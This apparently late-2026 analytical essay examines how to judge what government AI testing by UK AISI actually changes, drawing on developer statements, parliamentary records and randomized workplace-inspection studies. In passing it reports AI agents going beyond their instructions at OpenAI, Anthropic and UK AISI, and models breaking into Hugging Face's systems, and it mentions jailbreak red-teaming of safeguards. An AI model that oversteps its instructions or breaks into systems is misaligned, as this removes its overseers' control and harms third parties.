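The same method works for praise. The estimate again starts at 30%. If a developer would praise its government testers 90% of the time when they had changed the release and 60% of the time when they hadn't, praise raises the estimate only to 39%. A dated account of a particular repair is harder to produce if nothing happened. If a developer would publish one 30% of the time after a real change and 3% of the time otherwise, the account raises the estimate to 81%. These percentages are also invented, but they show why one awkward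 detail can be stronger evidence than a lot of praise.

### Preparing for a test

A government test could lead a company to change its model before testing begins. If the company knows that skilled testers will attack the model, it may fix weaknesses it would otherwise have left for later. The testers would then find fewer problems, and the test would appear from their report to have had little effect.

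Anthropic and OpenAI both did a lot of work to give the institutes access to their safeguards, but that work only made the tests possible. Neither company says it strengthened a safeguard because a government test was coming.

Developers describe some effects of testing beyond fixes to the tested model. Anthropic says the institutes tested its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored deployed models and how quickly it could respond, and identified areas where its ideas about possible attacks might need more support. OpenAI says the safeguards on its agents drew on lessons from protecting its models against biological misuse, including red-teaming by UK AISI and others. A test of one product can therefore help another that the institute did not test, a benefit that a count of flaws fixed in the tested model would miss.

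Developers have probably had more reason to prepare for government testing since June 2026, when Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. An internal instruction to engineers to fix a weakness before the government's testers arrived would be good evidence that they do prepare. Without such evidence, preparation is plausible but undocumented.

Expecting a test could also do harm if a company tunes its filters to the kinds of questions the institute usually asks, or cuts back its own testing because somebody else will check. These harms would be as hard to see from outside as the benefits.

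### Warnings and policy

Governments can use test results even when developers ignore them, and there are more public records of governments using them. When British ministers wrote to business leaders in April 2026, they cited UK AISI's finding on Mythos but gave the same advice as before.

In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) went a little further. He cited UK AISI's result that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He then listed government actions, including £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The result supports this spending, but Narayan didn't say it was the reason for it. The money came from a wider defence investment plan.

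He linked possible new rules more directly to incidents over the summer, when AI agents went beyond their instructions during work at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself. He said the government would consider whether these incidents called for clearer or stronger protections in its cybersecurity framework, and UK AISI would provide evidence. The institute may therefore influence policy partly through an accident in its own testing.

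Testing may also have made ministers more comfortable without a licensing law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that UK AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce risks, and that this, combined with enforcing existing laws afterwards, seemed "an appropriate starting position". The exchange, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, shows that he used the institute to defend the current system, but it doesn't show that he would have backed a licensing law if the institute didn't exist. If voluntary testing does replace binding rules, its overall effect on safety could be smaller than the list of repairs suggests, or even negative.

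In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) used the example of UK AISI to argue for more legislation. It called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's.

Other countries have copied the institute too. The New York Times reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and that Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. An Australian think tank director who helped organise the visit called the British institute a template for others, which is somewhat better evidence of its influence than the timing alone.

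### How researchers measure the effect of inspections

Workplace safety inspections raise the same question. Levine (2012), an economist, told Congress that people had argued for decades about whether inspections by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, did any good. Comparing inspected workplaces with others can mislead, because inspectors tend to visit the dangerous ones. UK AISI has the same problem because it chooses models by estimated risk, so the models it tests may have more flaws than the ones it skips, even if its testing helps.

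California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries (confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs. AI testing has no similar comparison group to show what happens without it.

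A larger study by the same three researchers shows how hard such effects can be to detect. It covered 13,251 American workplaces entered in a federal lottery for inspections. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, reports that workplaces picked in the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so the foundation called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Inspectors also later visited 24% of the workplaces that were not picked, which made the comparison less clear.

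Both studies also leave out the effect of preparing for a possible inspection. Every workplace in the comparison could expect that it might be visited, so any improvement made out of fear of inspection would appear in both the inspected and uninspected groups.

An AI institute couldn't easily copy this design. UK AISI had tested only about 30 models by the end of 2025, far too few to detect an effect of 3%. The effect on hard-to-find flaws might be much larger, and a small trial could detect an increase in the share fixed from 30% to 90%. But a trial would mean deliberately leaving some dangerous models untested or keeping quiet about known flaws, and few people would accept that.

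Kelly and others reported that UK AISI's access was interrupted in September 2026, but the interruption affected too few models to substitute for a trial. Comparisons over time, such as the institute's finding of a fortyfold difference in jailbreaking effort, don't isolate the effect of testing, because developers improve their safeguards for many reasons.

Official performance figures don't help much. In its annual report, DSIT, the science ministry, counts models tested, staff hired and reports published. Its only key indicator for the goal of "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who say they have seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 66% in mid-2025. That figure would hardly change however many dangerous jailbreaks UK AISI found.

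The study *AI auditing* (2024) found that the impact of academic audits is rarely obvious at publication and becomes apparent gradually, which suggests some patience in judging them. But some effects were easy to see. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures for training AI, withdrew it after an audit, and the public could read the criticism and see that the dataset was gone. When a test is confidential, the public cannot see the criticism and usually cannot see the repair either. The study also warns of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit as a smokescreen. Confidential testing makes this easier, because a company can mention the test without revealing the result.

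### Records that would help

A few ordinary records would answer many of these questions:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The developer's dated list of known flaws, fixed before it sees the institute's findings | Which findings were new to the developer |
| Dated findings from the institute | Whether they arrived before the repair and the release |
| The developer's response to each finding | What it changed, what it refused to change, and why |
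| Results of a retest on the released version | Whether the repair worked |
| The institute's confidential report, published after a delay | Whether the developer's public account was fair, including for tests that led to no repair |
| A review of all these by auditors or legislators | Whether the records are complete and the redactions justified |

The first record matters most for estimating counterfactual influence, but developers hardly ever publish it. In the example of the 12 invented flaws, suppose the developer's list already contained four of them. If the developer fixes 90% of the flaws it knows about, it would fix 10.8 with the institute's test and at least 3.6 without it, so the test added at most 7.2 fixes. Now suppose that private testers, who haven't seen the institute's findings, discover another five of the 12 before release. Without the institute, the developer would have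 known about nine and fixed 8.1, so the estimate falls to 2.7. This still isn't exact, because somebody might have found the last three, but it is far better than a guess. Neither company would have to publish details that an attacker could use.

Charnock and colleagues propose similar records for outside evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for responding and report its progress. Serious concerns it left unresolved would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body.

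The proposal is about risks from AI that developers use internally, but most of it would suit government tests equally well. Deep access alone isn't enough. METR and Redwood Research, another private group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

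Auditors may soon be able to check such records. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, but that audit covers whether they comply with the law, not what a government test changed. Brundage and colleagues define auditing to include verifying developers' safety claims with non-public information. "We fixed the flaws that UK AISI reported" is such a claim, and an auditor with the dated records could probably check it in a few days.

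Legislators have more authority than auditors but have struggled even to get a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to UK AISI's director that the committee he chairs had asked to see the institute in July and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away. It appeared before the committee on 13 October, after members questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

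Members of Parliament have tended to ask broad questions. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister how confident the government was that developers' pre-deployment evaluations were robust enough. A minister can answer that with a general assurance. A request for three numbers would be harder to avoid: how many flaws UK AISI reported before a given release, how many of them the developer already knew about, and how many it had fixed by launch. If even the totals for one model were too sensitive, the committee could ask for them across a year.
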